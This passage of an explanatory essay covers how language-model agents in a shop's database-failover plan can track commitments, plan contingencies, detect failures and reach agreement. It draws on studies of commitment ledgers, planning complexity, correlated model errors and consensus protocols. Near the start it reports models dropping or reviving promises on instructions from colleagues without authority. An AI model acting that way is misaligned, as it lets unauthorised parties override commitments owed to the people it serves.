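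Llama dropped 64% of promises that nobody had cancelled, so the 61% it dropped after the message is little evidence of obedience. Among the other models, the smaller ones tended to acknowledge a cancellation politely and then carry out the promise a few turns later. The larger ones remembered the cancellation but accepted cancellations from almost anyone. When a peer directly cancelled a promise, Qwen3.8-27B dropped it in 89% of runs and gpt-6.1-sol in 83%. In runs without a policy, every model except gpt-6.1-sol complied at least two thirds of the time when a colleague tried to revive a promise that the creditor had cancelled.

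The researchers then supplied missing information to see which error it would correct. When they added a continuously updated note of who was owed the promise, unauthorised release fell in most models. But Gemma's override rate, counting cancellations by the creditor or a named colleague, rose from 53% to 74% because the note still listed an open commitment to Alice after she had cancelled it. Adding the commitment's current status to the note lowered the rate to 32%.

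No real assistant has a perfect note of this kind, so Wei and colleagues also let the models keep their own ledger. Override almost disappeared in four of the five models. Without the policy, though, the models recorded cancellations from people who had no authority to make them, and then acted on them. With both the ledger and the policy, gpt-6-luna reached 83% accuracy, against 49% with the policy alone. The other four models gained between 4 and 10 points, which could be due to chance.

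The chats were scripted, and the assistant served human colleagues. Nobody has shown that the same rates hold when one agent cancels another's duty, as Watcher might try to cancel Gate's. Still, the results support keeping each commitment's current status and the name of whoever last changed it in the shop's record, both of which the bare notation lacks. They also support checking that name with a fixed program, since even the best model with a policy got about one episode in five wrong.

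### Two agents and a referee program

GenCoord, the Minecraft system that records each agent's obligations to the other, combines most of these pieces in one working program. Zhu and colleagues designed it for cases where each agent has information its partner lacks. For instance, one agent can see an order for a crafting table, while the other can see which of them is supposed to make it.

The agents don't chat. One of them sends a proposal that lists its own steps and the steps it requests from its partner, in a compact code. A proposal from Gate might look like this:

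```
SELF close(path=old) > confirm(to=standby)
REQ standby take_over(copy=current)
```

The sign ">" means that one step comes before the next. The partner answers with the work it will do, and a fixed program called the resolver compares this answer with the request. It checks that the partner's steps match the request, that both sides agree on what they will exchange, and that no step ends up waiting for itself. A commitment exists only after these checks pass. This process shows consent, which a developer's list can't, and rejects some bad plans before anyone acts.

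In a second mode, the partner uses its private information to accept the proposal, reject it or make a counteroffer. For example, if the partner isn't allowed to make the table, it can ask the first agent to make it and hand it over instead of the planks. The first agent then revises its proposal. A rejection creates no commitment. The counteroffers come from a fixed set of alternatives, so the exchange is narrower than open negotiation.

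Once the resolver has accepted a division of work, Zhu and colleagues write the two obligations in Singh's notation:

> C(sender, receiver, ⊤, the receiver has verifiably received the goods)
>
> C(receiver, sender, the receiver has verifiably received the goods, the promised outcome)

The program verifies the transfer by reading the inventories in the game rather than relying on the agents' reports. It records receipt as an event, so the sender's delivery still counts after the partner has used up the planks. In the shop, Gate's confirmation should likewise refer to a test showing that the path rejects writes, and the log should keep that result even if someone reopens the path the next day.

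GenCoord checks separately whether agents fulfilled their commitment and whether they completed the original task, and the two results can differ widely. In one experiment, the researchers gave a hosted DeepSeek model feedback that pointed to the wrong division of work. The agents formed 403 commitments in 480 trials and fulfilled all of them, delivering the right product each time. But the wrong agent had made the product, so no trial succeeded at the original task. In another test, agents had to work from descriptions of the task in ordinary language. Of 2,198 failures after agents had formed a commitment, 2,181 came from carrying out the wrong assignment correctly and only 17 from errors in execution. A checker that tested only commitments would have missed nearly all of these failures.

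The main experiments measure the overhead of coordination. Zhu and colleagues trained a small language model (0.8 billion parameters) to coordinate in three formats, and it completed all 128 tasks in each.

| Format | Median time to form a commitment | Median length of the whole episode |
|---|---|---|
| Compact code | 2.27 seconds | 24.9 seconds |
| JSON, a standard data format, with the same fields | 7.07 seconds | 29.9 seconds |
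| Free-form messages | 7.13 seconds | 30.1 seconds |

The compact code cut the time agents took to reach a commitment by 68.2% compared with free-form messages. Structured JSON messages took almost as long as free-form ones, so the saving comes from writing less. With the DeepSeek model, which runs on a remote server, the compact code cut the average time by only 30.4%. Agents again completed nearly every task with both formats, so these results don't show that a formal commitment makes agents more successful than conversation does.

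Success did rise in a different comparison, on types of task that the model had not seen in training. It rose from 91.3% when each commitment covered only the next stage to 98.1% when each covered several stages. The agents also made about a third fewer decisions. These results favour settling a whole sequence in advance, at least when nothing unexpected happens partway through.

Nothing unexpected happened in these tests. Two agents with the same set of skills worked in an unchanging world, and every message arrived. Zhu and colleagues say that they did not measure what it takes to revise a long commitment after the world has changed, which is when a contingency plan has to work. Requests that spell out all of the partner's steps should carry over more easily. An ordinary program can carry out those steps without asking a language model again, so Standby's takeover could run as a fixed script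 once Gate's confirmation has passed the check.

### From prose to rules

Few of the people who write contingency plans can also write formal logic. Language models might do the translation. Kouvaras, Mantenoglou and Artikis (2026), in *LLMs for Executable Multi-Agent System Specification Generation*, tested this with the Event Calculus, a logic for reasoning about events and their effects over time. Its rules state which events start or end a condition. Once a condition has started, it continues until some event ends it. The beginning of Gate's duty could read:

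```
initiatedAt(owes(gate, closed_path) = true, T) ←
    happensAt(declare(watcher), T),
    holdsAt(plan = in_force, T)
```

This means that if Watcher declares a failure at time T while the plan is in force, Gate has a duty, starting at T, to close the path. Further rules would end the duty when the path closes or the engineer cancels. A program can apply the rules to messages as they arrive and report which duties are active at any moment.

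The researchers gave three models from 2025, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet-4, an explanation of the language and some worked examples. They then described seven systems in plain English, including a negotiation, a committee vote and a formal argument, and asked each model five times to write the rules. Experts had written between 9 and 32 rules for each system. For the six systems with data, the researchers ran the models' rules and the experts' rules on logs of events and compared the periods for which each condition held. In all six, at least one model matched the experts perfectly or almost perfectly. Claude did so in five, and GPT-5 did best on the formal argument.

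Two of the mistakes would be serious in the shop. In the argument, a concession was supposed to take effect if it was unobjectionable or if nobody objected, but Claude sometimes wrote rules that required both. If a model made the same mistake with "Watcher or the engineer declares a failure", the plan would never start while Watcher was down. In the committee vote, Gemini left out the rule that clears the votes before a new round, so old votes could count again. In the shop, a confirmation that Gate gave during last month's outage might still count, and Standby would then take over before Gate had closed anything. Other errors were harmless, such as extra rules that repeated what the logic already implied.

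The English descriptions in this test were also unusually careful. Kouvaras and colleagues found that the models did better when the text numbered the separate conditions, stated what starts and ends each state, and warned that some terms would be defined later. A writer who can do all this has already removed much of the plan's ambiguity. The researchers could also compare each result with an expert's version. A developer with a new plan won't have one, but can write a few short logs for which the right answer is obvious and test the result on them. A log in which only the engineer declares a failure would reveal an "or" that has become an "and", and a log with two outages in one week would reveal a confirmation that wasn't cleared after the first.

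## Which contingencies should be settled in advance?

The developer has to write, check and update every rule in the shop's plan, so each event the plan covers adds work. The most complete plan would specify what each agent does after anything it could observe. Even a tiny example has far too many such plans to compare by hand.

### A plan for every sequence of observations

Suppose Gate acts three times, a few seconds apart. Each time it can accept writes, stop writes or ask Watcher for news. Between actions, either a declaration arrives from Watcher or nothing does. One complete plan for Gate looks like this:

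| What Gate has observed so far | Gate's action |
|---|---|
| Start of the plan | Accept writes |
| Nothing | Accept writes |
| Declaration | Stop writes |
| Nothing, nothing | Accept writes |
| Nothing, declaration | Stop writes |
| Declaration, nothing | Stop writes |
| Declaration, declaration | Stop writes |

This is a *policy tree*, in which each new observation leads down one of two branches. A complete joint plan has one tree per agent. Standby's tree might branch on whether Gate has confirmed that the path is closed, but it can't branch on Watcher's message to Gate, because Standby doesn't see it.

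The standard mathematical model of this situation is the *decentralised partially observable Markov decision process*, or Dec-POMDP. Under the definition in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013), the world is in some state at each step, such as "main database down, path open", and every agent chooses an action. The actions together determine how likely each next state is and what reward the team receives. Each agent then gets its own observation, which may reveal only part of the state. The problem is to find the set of trees with the highest expected total reward over a fixed number of steps.

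Gate's tree has 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 decision points. With three possible actions at each, there are 3<sup>7</sup> = 2,187 possible trees. Two agents with such trees have 2,187² = 4,782,969 possible pairs. The developer can't pick the best tree for each agent separately, because whether Gate should stop writes depends on what Standby will do. A fourth step adds eight decision points, which gives one agent 3<sup>15</sup> = 14,348,907 possible trees and two agents about 206 trillion pairs.

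### What the hardness result implies

A good algorithm doesn't have to try every pair, but Bernstein and colleagues prove that the problem is NEXP-complete (NEXP stands for nondeterministic exponential time) for two or more agents. So no algorithm can solve every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and the worst cases probably take doubly exponential time. For a single agent with incomplete information, known exact methods need only exponential time.

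The proof uses a tiling game. The environment picks two squares on a large grid and shows one to each agent. Without talking, each agent names a tile for its square. The team loses if the two answers couldn't belong to one valid tiling, for example if the agents saw the same square but named different tiles. On a grid with about a million squares to a side, an agent learns its square from 40 yes-or-no observations. To be sure of winning, the agents need a matching answer ready for each of about a trillion squares.

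With three or more agents, the problem remains this hard even if their observations together always reveal the exact state, because no agent has all of that information. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) attributes the extra difficulty to the lack of a common belief about the state, and notes that a channel that makes every observation public removes it. Ordinary messaging helps less. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) found that adding communication improved performance but left the worst-case complexity unchanged in every class of problem it considered.

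The theorem concerns finding the best possible plan in the worst case. Goldman and Zilberstein also identify restricted classes of problems that algorithms can solve exactly in polynomial time. The shop's developer needs only a plan that is safe and good enough.

Named triggers make the search much smaller. Suppose each agent has three prepared responses and chooses between them based only on whether Watcher has declared trigger A, trigger B or neither. Each agent then has 3<sup>3</sup> = 27 possible plans, so two agents have 729 possible pairs of plans, however long the shift lasts. The best of these pairs may be worse than the best pair of full trees. The small count also assumes that Gate and Standby always know about the same declaration, which agents with separate observations can't safely assume.

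The developer can limit the number of triggers by grouping events according to the response they need. For example, if a power cut and a crashed disk both require a takeover, one trigger can cover them.

### Following the plan or making a new one

When no trigger covers an event, the agents have to plan on the spot. This lets them respond to events nobody foresaw, but it takes time and messages, whereas agents with a locker-room agreement can act immediately without communicating.

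*Learning When to Plan* (2025) lists three drawbacks of making a new plan: computation, delay, and the instability that comes from changing plans too often. Delay does almost no harm in its test games because the world pauses while the agent thinks, but the shop's customers don't pause. Delay can also be worse in a team. *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck* (2026) describes how each request for a new plan includes recent observations, records of failures and messages from other agents. As more agents contribute, replanning becomes slower and its duration harder to predict. The paper proposes limiting the length of each request and giving it a deadline.

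Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, studied how often an agent should reconsider its plan. They compared bold agents, which finish their current plan before reconsidering, with cautious ones, which reconsider at every opportunity. The agents moved around a simulated grid called Tileworld and scored points by reaching holes before the holes vanished. The bold agents did better when the grid changed slowly, and the cautious ones did better when it changed fast.

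Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, let the agent decide as it went along whether to reconsider its plan. It carried out the next step unless it estimated that deliberating would be worth the time. This agent did better than agents with a fixed policy, but it had to know in advance how its world tended to change, and a shop that has had only one outage can't supply that knowledge.

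Language models face a similar choice about how far ahead to commit. In *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) had models look for a coin in a nine-room building without telling them how the rooms were connected. "Aggressive" agents guessed the missing connections and planned all the way to the coin, while "conservative" agents planned only as far as they had seen. The two succeeded about equally often. When the aggressive agents had accurate statistics about the layouts, they needed around 40% fewer calls to the model but still made more failed attempts. Without the statistics, guessing saved few calls.

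The models also treated the statistics almost as facts. Huang and colleagues didn't test what happens when such statistics are wrong, but relying on them would be dangerous in the shop. Even if Gate closed the path promptly in the last ten outages, Standby must still wait for a confirmation in the eleventh. Huang and colleagues recommend long commitments when assumptions are reliable and mistakes are easy to undo, but a mistaken takeover is hard to undo.

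### When others rely on the plan

If making a new plan took no time and cost nothing, a single agent would have little reason to stick with an old one. A team is different. Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, models an agent whose plan has just broken. Its three options have these values:

> repair the plan: V − Δ − c<sub>R</sub> − σD<sub>R</sub>
>
> make a new plan: V − c<sub>P</sub> − σD<sub>P</sub>
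>
> abandon the goal: W

V is the value of the best plan now available, and Δ is how far the repaired plan's value falls below V. The c terms are the costs of repairing and replanning. Each D counts the steps that are in the old plan or the new one but not both, and σ is the cost to others of each such step.

In an invented case, Gate's usual command for stopping writes fails. Gate can repair its plan by substituting a slower command, or ask a model for a new recovery plan. Let V be 100. The repaired plan loses 10 because it is worse, 2 as a penalty for making it, and 2σ because its D is 2, so it is worth 88 − 2σ. The new plan loses 6 as a penalty for making it and 8σ because its D is 8, so it is worth 94 − 8σ. Repair is better once σ is above 1. If replanning had no penalty, repair would still be better once σ was above 2, but with σ at zero Gate should always take the new plan. Tewari concludes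 more generally that when replanning has no penalty, the only reason to keep a worse plan is that others depend on it.

The shape of a plan also affects how easily it breaks. If a random step fails, the average number of steps that someone has to recheck, including the failed one, is

> 1 + R/n

where n is the number of steps and R is the number of pairs in which one step depends, directly or indirectly, on the other. The shop's plan has a chain of four steps (Watcher declares, Gate closes the path, Gate confirms, Standby takes over) and one separate step, the alert to the engineer. R is 6 and n is 5, so the average is 2.2. If the alert had to wait until after the takeover, the average would rise to 3, and any failure in the chain would also keep the engineer from hearing about it.

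Tewari's model has only one agent and represents everyone else with a single number, σ, so it doesn't show how a team would agree on a new plan. It does suggest fixing in advance the steps where agents depend most on each other. Gate and Standby rely on each other until the takeover is complete, so the developer should settle the steps up to that point. Repairing the old database afterwards involves fewer such dependencies, so the agents can plan it once they know what broke.

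### When two plans apply at once

Suppose the developer adds a second plan. If the payment company reports that customers have paid for orders the shop hasn't recorded, Gate must keep the write path open until those orders are recorded. Both plans are sensible, but a failing main database can trigger both, and Gate would then have to stop writes and also keep them open. If both plans are just paragraphs in Gate's instructions, the model has to choose between them during the outage, and it may not choose the same way each time.

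The simplest solution is to rank the plans. The switch to the standby should outrank the payment plan, because the shop can refund a payment more easily than it can merge two conflicting sets of records. Every agent needs the same ranking. If Gate put the payment plan first while Standby expected the switch, Standby would wait for a confirmation that never came. The ranking should also specify whether the lower plan is cancelled or only postponed, since the customers have still paid.

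The developer can choose a default action for conflicts that the ranking doesn't cover, but it has to suit the setting. In the shop, Gate could close the path and call the engineer, which loses orders but keeps the records sound. In a hospital system, stopping might do more harm than carrying on.

A third solution is to write a separate entry for the combination. Gate could close the path and save the paid orders in a queue until Standby has taken over, which is better than following either plan alone. But ten triggers can occur in 1,013 combinations of two or more, and nobody will write an entry for each. Separate entries make the most sense for triggers that share a likely cause, as these two do.

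The second trigger may also arrive while the first plan is still being carried out. Once Standby has begun to take over, even a higher-ranked plan shouldn't reopen the old path. Each plan therefore needs a rule for when another may interrupt it.

If the duties are written in a fixed format, a program can check every pair of plans to see whether together they give any agent incompatible orders. The program needs a list of results that exclude each other, such as the same path being open and closed. Deciding whether two triggers can happen at the same time requires knowledge of the shop.

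### Can language models write these plans?

Language models used to fail at even simple planning tasks, but the best ones no longer do. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave models 360 new tasks in eight domains and checked every plan with a program. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, and the best conventional planning program solved 234. Gemini still solved 231 after the researchers replaced all meaningful names with random strings. Some of the models' valid plans had more than 200 steps. But each task required only a single sequence of actions from a known starting point, so the plans had no conditional steps.

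A plan's author also has to recognise when no plan can work. For example, if Gate is unreachable and nobody else can close the path, the shop can't both switch databases and rule out split brain. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) included ten impossible tasks among its 50. Across all the methods tested, the models recognised that a task was impossible in only 32 of 360 attempts. The study deliberately used models without built-in extended reasoning, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, so newer models may do better.

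The same experiments give some support to planning first. The best setup solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it wrote out the whole plan beforehand, while the best agent that acted step by step solved 40%. The step-by-step agents could look up the current state before acting, but did so for only 7.3% of their actions.

A team's plan can be impossible to complete even if every agent carries out its steps correctly. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *When Planning Fails Despite Correct Execution*, tried to catch such plans before agents act on them. Three agents with different records of the work so far score several candidate plans, and each also estimates how the others would score them. The system prefers plans whose scores stay stable across these viewpoints. This raised success by an average of 9.75% across six benchmarks. The shop's developer could likewise ask Gate and Standby to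 review a draft, since Gate might know that its password is about to expire. Their agreement wouldn't prove the plan sound, because they could share a mistaken assumption.

None of these three studies asked a model for a policy tree, let alone matching trees for several agents. A developer can get closer to what the studies tested by splitting the plan into branches, so that "Gate confirms" and "Gate does not confirm" become separate tasks, each with a known starting point. A program can then check the plan for each branch. That check won't show whether Standby can tell which branch it is on.

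### Choosing the events

An event deserves its own plan if the expected saving is greater than the cost of having the plan:

> p(L<sub>1</sub> − L<sub>2</sub>) > K + fH

Here p is the chance that the event happens while the plan is in force. L<sub>1</sub> is the loss if the agents improvise, and L<sub>2</sub> is the loss if they follow the plan. K is the cost of writing and maintaining the plan, f is the expected number of false alarms, and H is the harm from each.

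Suppose the shop has a 50% chance of a database failure in a year. Improvising would cost $20,000 and following the plan $4,000, so the expected saving is $8,000. If upkeep costs $3,000 and the developer expects two false alarms at $1,000 each, the total is $5,000 and the plan is worth having. For a flood with a 1% chance and the same losses, the expected saving is only $160. That is too little to justify a separate plan, but the existing plan may cover the flood if the water also stops the main database from responding.

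The gap between L<sub>1</sub> and L<sub>2</sub> tends to be large when the agents can't talk during the event, have no time to think, or could do something irreversible unless their actions fit together. It is small when one agent can handle the event alone, or when everyone can safely wait for the engineer.

For rare events, p is a guess, and L<sub>2</sub> is hard to estimate for a plan that nobody has tried in a drill. The formula also treats each plan separately, but every new plan can conflict with those already in force, so K rises as the list grows. Finally, the formula can rank only events that somebody has thought of. For everything else, the shop needs one general entry that doesn't depend on a diagnosis: if an agent can't tell which plan applies, it starts nothing irreversible, tells the others and calls the engineer.

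## How do the agents come to agree that the event has happened?

The switch in the shop starts with a declaration from Watcher. Gate can act on the declaration only if it arrives, and Watcher can't be sure that it has. An acknowledgement from Gate would settle that for Watcher, but then Gate wouldn't know whether its acknowledgement had arrived. Computer scientists have known since the 1970s that sending more messages doesn't solve this problem.

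### Two generals and a messenger

The standard version of this question is the coordinated attack problem, which Jim Gray introduced in 1978. Halpern and Moses (1990) connected it to common knowledge in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*. Two divisions of an army are camped on separate hilltops, with the enemy in the valley below. They will win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone will lose. The generals can communicate only through a messenger, who needs an hour for the trip and may get lost or captured. Neither general will attack without being sure that the other will too.

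General A sends the message "attack at dawn". A won't attack without knowing that it arrived, so B sends an acknowledgement. But B knows that A is waiting for the acknowledgement, so B won't attack without knowing that it arrived, and A has to acknowledge the acknowledgement. Halpern and Moses prove that no finite number of messages is enough:

1. If no message arrives, B doesn't know about the attack, so the generals can't attack together.
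2. Suppose that k delivered messages are not enough, but k + 1 are.
3. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived.
4. Since neither general ever attacks alone, the receiver must attack even if the last message gets lost.
5. The last message therefore makes no difference, and k messages were enough after all, which contradicts step 2.

The generals can't guarantee a joint attack even when every message arrives, because they must allow for one being lost. Each delivered message adds at most one level of "A knows that B knows", and the guarantee requires common knowledge, which is every level at once. More generally, if messages can always fail, they can't make anything common knowledge that wouldn't have become so without them. A shared clock can create common knowledge without messages. At five o'clock, everyone who can see the clock has common knowledge that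 it is five.

Halpern and Moses show that even when the generals may attack at different times, no procedure can guarantee that if one attacks, the other eventually will. But a procedure can make this very likely. If each messenger has a 10% chance of getting lost and A sends three, B has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hearing nothing. This assumes that the messengers get lost independently. If Watcher sends three copies of its declaration over one broken cable, Gate receives none.

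### Weaker forms of agreement

Agents can fail to gain common knowledge even if every message arrives. In another of Halpern and Moses's examples, a message takes either no time or exactly ε seconds, and both parties know this. The sender has to wait ε seconds to be sure that the message has arrived. The receiver doesn't know when the message was sent, so it has to wait another ε seconds to be sure that the sender is sure, and each further level of knowledge takes another ε seconds. Writing the sending time in the message would solve this if the two shared a clock, but real clocks never agree exactly. Strictly speaking, even the students who hear a classmate announce that the instructor will be late don't gain common knowledge, because each may take in the announcement at a slightly different moment.

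Real systems coordinate anyway, and Halpern and Moses conclude that they must need less than common knowledge. They describe common knowledge of a fact φ as a state X that satisfies

> X ≡ E(φ ∧ X)

where E means "everyone knows". In this state, everyone knows φ and knows that the group is in this state. They get three weaker states by replacing E with something easier to achieve.

| Everyone knows… | What it requires | What the group can then do |
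|---|---|---|
| within ε seconds of one another | Messages always arrive, and their delays differ by at most ε | Act within ε seconds of one another |
| when their own clock reads T | A known limit on message delay and on how far the clocks differ | Act at an agreed clock time |
| eventually | Messages always arrive, however late | All act sooner or later |

The shop can switch safely without any of these. The generals need common knowledge because they must attack simultaneously, whereas Gate and Standby act in a fixed order. *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (Moses, 2016) shows that actions in a fixed order require only nested knowledge, a limited chain of "knows that the other knows". *Causality, Knowledge and Coordination in Distributed Systems* (2011) shows that agents responding to a trigger in order need at least this much. Standby has to know that Gate has acted on the declaration,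 and one confirmation from Gate is enough. Gate can risk losing that confirmation because the shop would then stay closed with its records intact, whereas a general who attacks alone loses the battle.

The weaker states matter for reopening the shop. The developer can guarantee that Standby takes over at some point only if every message eventually arrives. To guarantee that it takes over within 20 seconds, the developer also needs a limit on how long messages take. The agents' clocks can differ, so Watcher should also include its own clock time in the declaration to let all the agents agree on whether the plan had already expired.

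### Failed or only slow?

Before Watcher declares anything, it has to decide what it means when the database doesn't answer. If message delays have no upper limit, waiting can't show whether the database has crashed, because its answer may still be on the way. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in 1985 that no deterministic procedure can guarantee agreement in such a system if even one member might crash. *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (Chandra and Toueg, 1996) traces this result to the difficulty of telling a crashed member from a slow one. Harvard's lecture notes *Failure detectors* explain that services like Google can work despite the theorem because it assumes machines with no clock and no source of randomness.

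Chandra and Toueg let each machine use a failure detector that can make mistakes. They classify detectors by completeness, which requires a detector to suspect every crashed machine eventually, and accuracy, which limits how often it suspects working ones. In a typical design, the machines send one another regular heartbeats. If a heartbeat doesn't arrive in time, the receiver adds the sender to a list of suspects. If it arrives later, the receiver takes the sender off the list and allows it more time in future. Two machines can have different lists at the same moment, but with Chandra and Toueg's agreement procedures, false suspicions can delay a decision but never lead two machines to decide differently.

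In the shop, likewise, a false alarm causes an unnecessary switch but doesn't endanger the records, because Gate closes the old path first. An earlier system called Isis went further and made a false suspicion true by forcing the suspected process to crash.

A short time limit catches failures quickly but also turns ordinary delays into false alarms. In 2018, a 43-second network break was enough to make GitHub's databases switch over. The developer can compare limits by their yearly cost:

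> rTc + fH

Here r is the number of real failures a year, T is the limit in seconds, and c is the loss for each second of waiting. As before, f is the number of false alarms a year and H is the harm from each. The table uses the earlier figures of one failure every two years and $1,000 for a false alarm. The false alarm counts are invented, but the developer could estimate real ones from a log of past delays.

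| Limit | False alarms a year | Yearly cost if waiting costs $20 a second | Yearly cost if waiting costs $200 a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 12 | $12,100 | $13,000 |
| 30 seconds | 2 | $2,300 | $5,000 |
| 60 seconds | 0.5 | $1,100 | $6,500 |

The 30-second limit is the best of the three only if waiting is expensive.

Language-model agents are harder to monitor than databases. Gate may send nothing for a minute because its model is working on a long task. An ordinary program can send the heartbeats instead, but they show only that the program is running. The model may still not read a declaration.

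### Any member, all members or a majority

The shop has a single declarer, but the developer could instead have several agents watch the database and combine their reports. Suppose five agents each notice a real failure with probability 0.9 and raise a false alarm with probability 0.1 when the database is merely slow. These rates are illustrative and don't describe any particular model.

If all five must agree, they detect only 0.9<sup>5</sup> = 59% of failures. If any one of them can declare a failure, they almost never miss one, but they raise a false alarm in 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup> = 41% of harmless delays. A majority of three does much better on both counts. Its chance of detecting a failure is the chance that exactly three, four or five agents notice it:

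> 10(0.9)³(0.1)² + 5(0.9)⁴(0.1) + (0.9)⁵ = 0.073 + 0.328 + 0.590 = 0.991

The same sum with 0.9 and 0.1 swapped gives a false-alarm rate of 0.9%. Even this can be too high if failures are rare. With 100 harmless delays for every real failure, the majority would raise about 86 false alarms for every 99 failures it detected, so nearly half of its declarations would be wrong.

In the shop, requiring a majority of the three agents to agree would have prevented the false declaration when the cable to Standby broke, because Watcher and Gate were still getting answers. A majority can also declare a failure when Watcher is down. But the agents must exchange votes during the outage, when messages are most likely to go missing.

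The developer can use different rules for different steps. For example, the developer might let any agent call the engineer, since an unnecessary call does little harm, but require a majority to agree before the write path is closed. Requiring every agent to agree gives the most protection against false alarms, but then one crashed agent can block the plan.

### When the voters make the same mistakes

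A majority vote works well only when the agents make their errors independently. But five copies of one model with the same instructions may well misread the same log in the same way.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far errors coincide. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one sentence implied the other, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. The average correlation φ between two models' errors was 0.39, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical errors. The standard formula for the number of independent votes that k correlated voters are worth is

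> k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

By this formula, nine models are worth 2.2 independent votes, and adding more models with the same correlation could never raise this above 2.6. The majority was right on 72% of the pairs, whereas independent voters with the same individual error rates would have been right on about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong about one time in eleven.

To apply this figure to the shop, suppose the five agents give a single shared response 39% of the time and respond independently otherwise. The errors of any two agents then have a correlation of 0.39.

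| Rule | Failures detected, independent errors | False alarms, independent errors | Failures detected, correlated errors | False alarms, correlated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| Any of five | over 99.9% | 41% | 96% | 29% |
| Three of five | 99.1% | 0.9% | 95.6% | 4.4% |
| All five | 59% | 0.001% | 71% | 3.9% |

The majority still does better than one agent, but it has five times as many false alarms as it would if the agents' errors were independent. Other patterns of correlation would give somewhat different figures.

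Kohli's models came from different companies, so copies of one model could be worse. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) reports that identical agents produce highly correlated outputs, and that two agents with different models and personas outperformed 16 identical ones. But using models from several companies only partly solves the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. Models were more likely to agree on errors if they shared a developer. More accurate models were also more likely to do so, even when their developers and designs differed.

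Similar results come from other fields. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%.

In all these tests the models answered the same questions, and none had to detect an event. The shop's agents reach the database through separate connections, so errors from a faulty connection may well be independent, but errors in interpretation are less likely to be. If all three agents read the same misleading status page, a vote adds little. The developer would gain more from giving the agents different evidence, or giving one vote to a plain timer, than from adding more copies of the model.

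### A yes vote is a conditional commitment

Votes can also settle whether everyone will take part. Databases have long used a procedure called two-phase commit for changes that several machines must either all make or all abandon. Gray and Lamport (2004), in *Consensus on Transaction Commit*, describe it in detail. In the shop, a small program could act as coordinator and use it to adopt a new version of the plan at the start of a shift:

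1. One agent votes yes, and the coordinator asks the others to vote.
2. Each agent checks that it can do its part. Gate tests its password, for example, and Standby tests its copy. An agent that is ready saves a record of this where a crash can't erase it, and votes yes.
3. If everyone votes yes, the coordinator records the decision to commit and announces it. If an agent refuses or doesn't answer in time, the coordinator tells everyone to abort.
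4. Each agent follows the decision when it arrives, and never reverses it.

Before it votes, Gate can drop out for any reason. A yes vote commits it to accept the plan if the coordinator announces "commit":

> C(Gate, coordinator, the coordinator has announced "commit", Gate puts the plan into force)

From then on, Gate can't withdraw alone, much as in Gilbert's account of joint commitment. It also has to stay able to carry out the decision. The procedure avoids the circularity of "I will if you will" because each agent's commitment depends on the coordinator's announcement rather than directly on the other agents' intentions. If the agents vote on a numbered version of the text, the procedure also detects when the developer has updated Gate's copy but not Standby's.

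Two-phase commit guarantees only that no agent commits while another aborts. It doesn't guarantee that they all act at the same time, so it doesn't get around the proof about the generals. If the agents used it to activate the plan, Standby might receive the decision before Gate did, so Standby would still have to wait for Gate's confirmation that the path is closed.

Using the procedure for activation would let Gate find out, before closing the shop, whether Standby could take over. But a crashed agent could again block the plan. The procedure is better suited to adopting the plan at the start of a shift, since the shop can keep running if the vote fails.

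*Cordon* (2026) adapts the idea to language-model agents that use tools. It keeps a record of the changes an agent can undo, and holds back effects on the outside world until the whole task has passed a check. In the shop, Standby's announcement to the web servers that it is the new main database is an effect to hold back, because Standby can't easily undo it.

### If the coordinator crashes

Suppose all three agents have voted yes and the coordinator then crashes. Gate can't tell whether the coordinator decided to commit or to abort, and the coordinator may already have told Standby its decision. If Gate guesses, it may contradict Standby, so it has to wait until someone repairs the coordinator. The wait is a nuisance at the start of a shift, but during an outage it could keep the shop closed.

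The agents could appoint a new coordinator, but the old one may only have been slow. If it comes back, the two may announce different decisions. Gray and Lamport point out that a classic database textbook doesn't explain what a machine should do when two others both claim to be the coordinator.

Consensus protocols solve this problem by storing the decision on several machines. In the best-known one, Paxos, a leader proposes a decision to a group of machines called acceptors, and the decision is final once a majority has accepted it. Suppose there are three acceptors, and two have accepted "commit" when the leader fails:

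1. A new leader picks a higher ballot number than any it knows of and asks the acceptors what they have accepted so far.
2. It waits for answers from two of the three. At least one of these must have accepted "commit", because any two majorities share a member.
3. Since "commit" may already be final, the new leader has to propose it again and can't propose "abort".
4. If the old leader returns, acceptors that have answered the new one ignore its lower ballot number.

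In Paxos, two leaders can slow each other down, but they can't produce two different decisions. Gray and Lamport combine Paxos with two-phase commit in a procedure that uses 2F + 1 coordinators and keeps working if up to F of them fail. Five coordinators, for example, can survive two failures. Ordinary two-phase commit is the case where F is zero.

The extra coordinators don't replace Gate or Standby, so a plan that needs both can still fail if either is down. If a network failure separates the coordinators, any group without a majority has to stop deciding. Paxos also assumes that machines may crash but never act incorrectly, which is a strong assumption for a language-model agent. A classic result is that N members can tolerate B members that behave arbitrarily only if N ≥ 3B + 1, so tolerating one takes at least four members.

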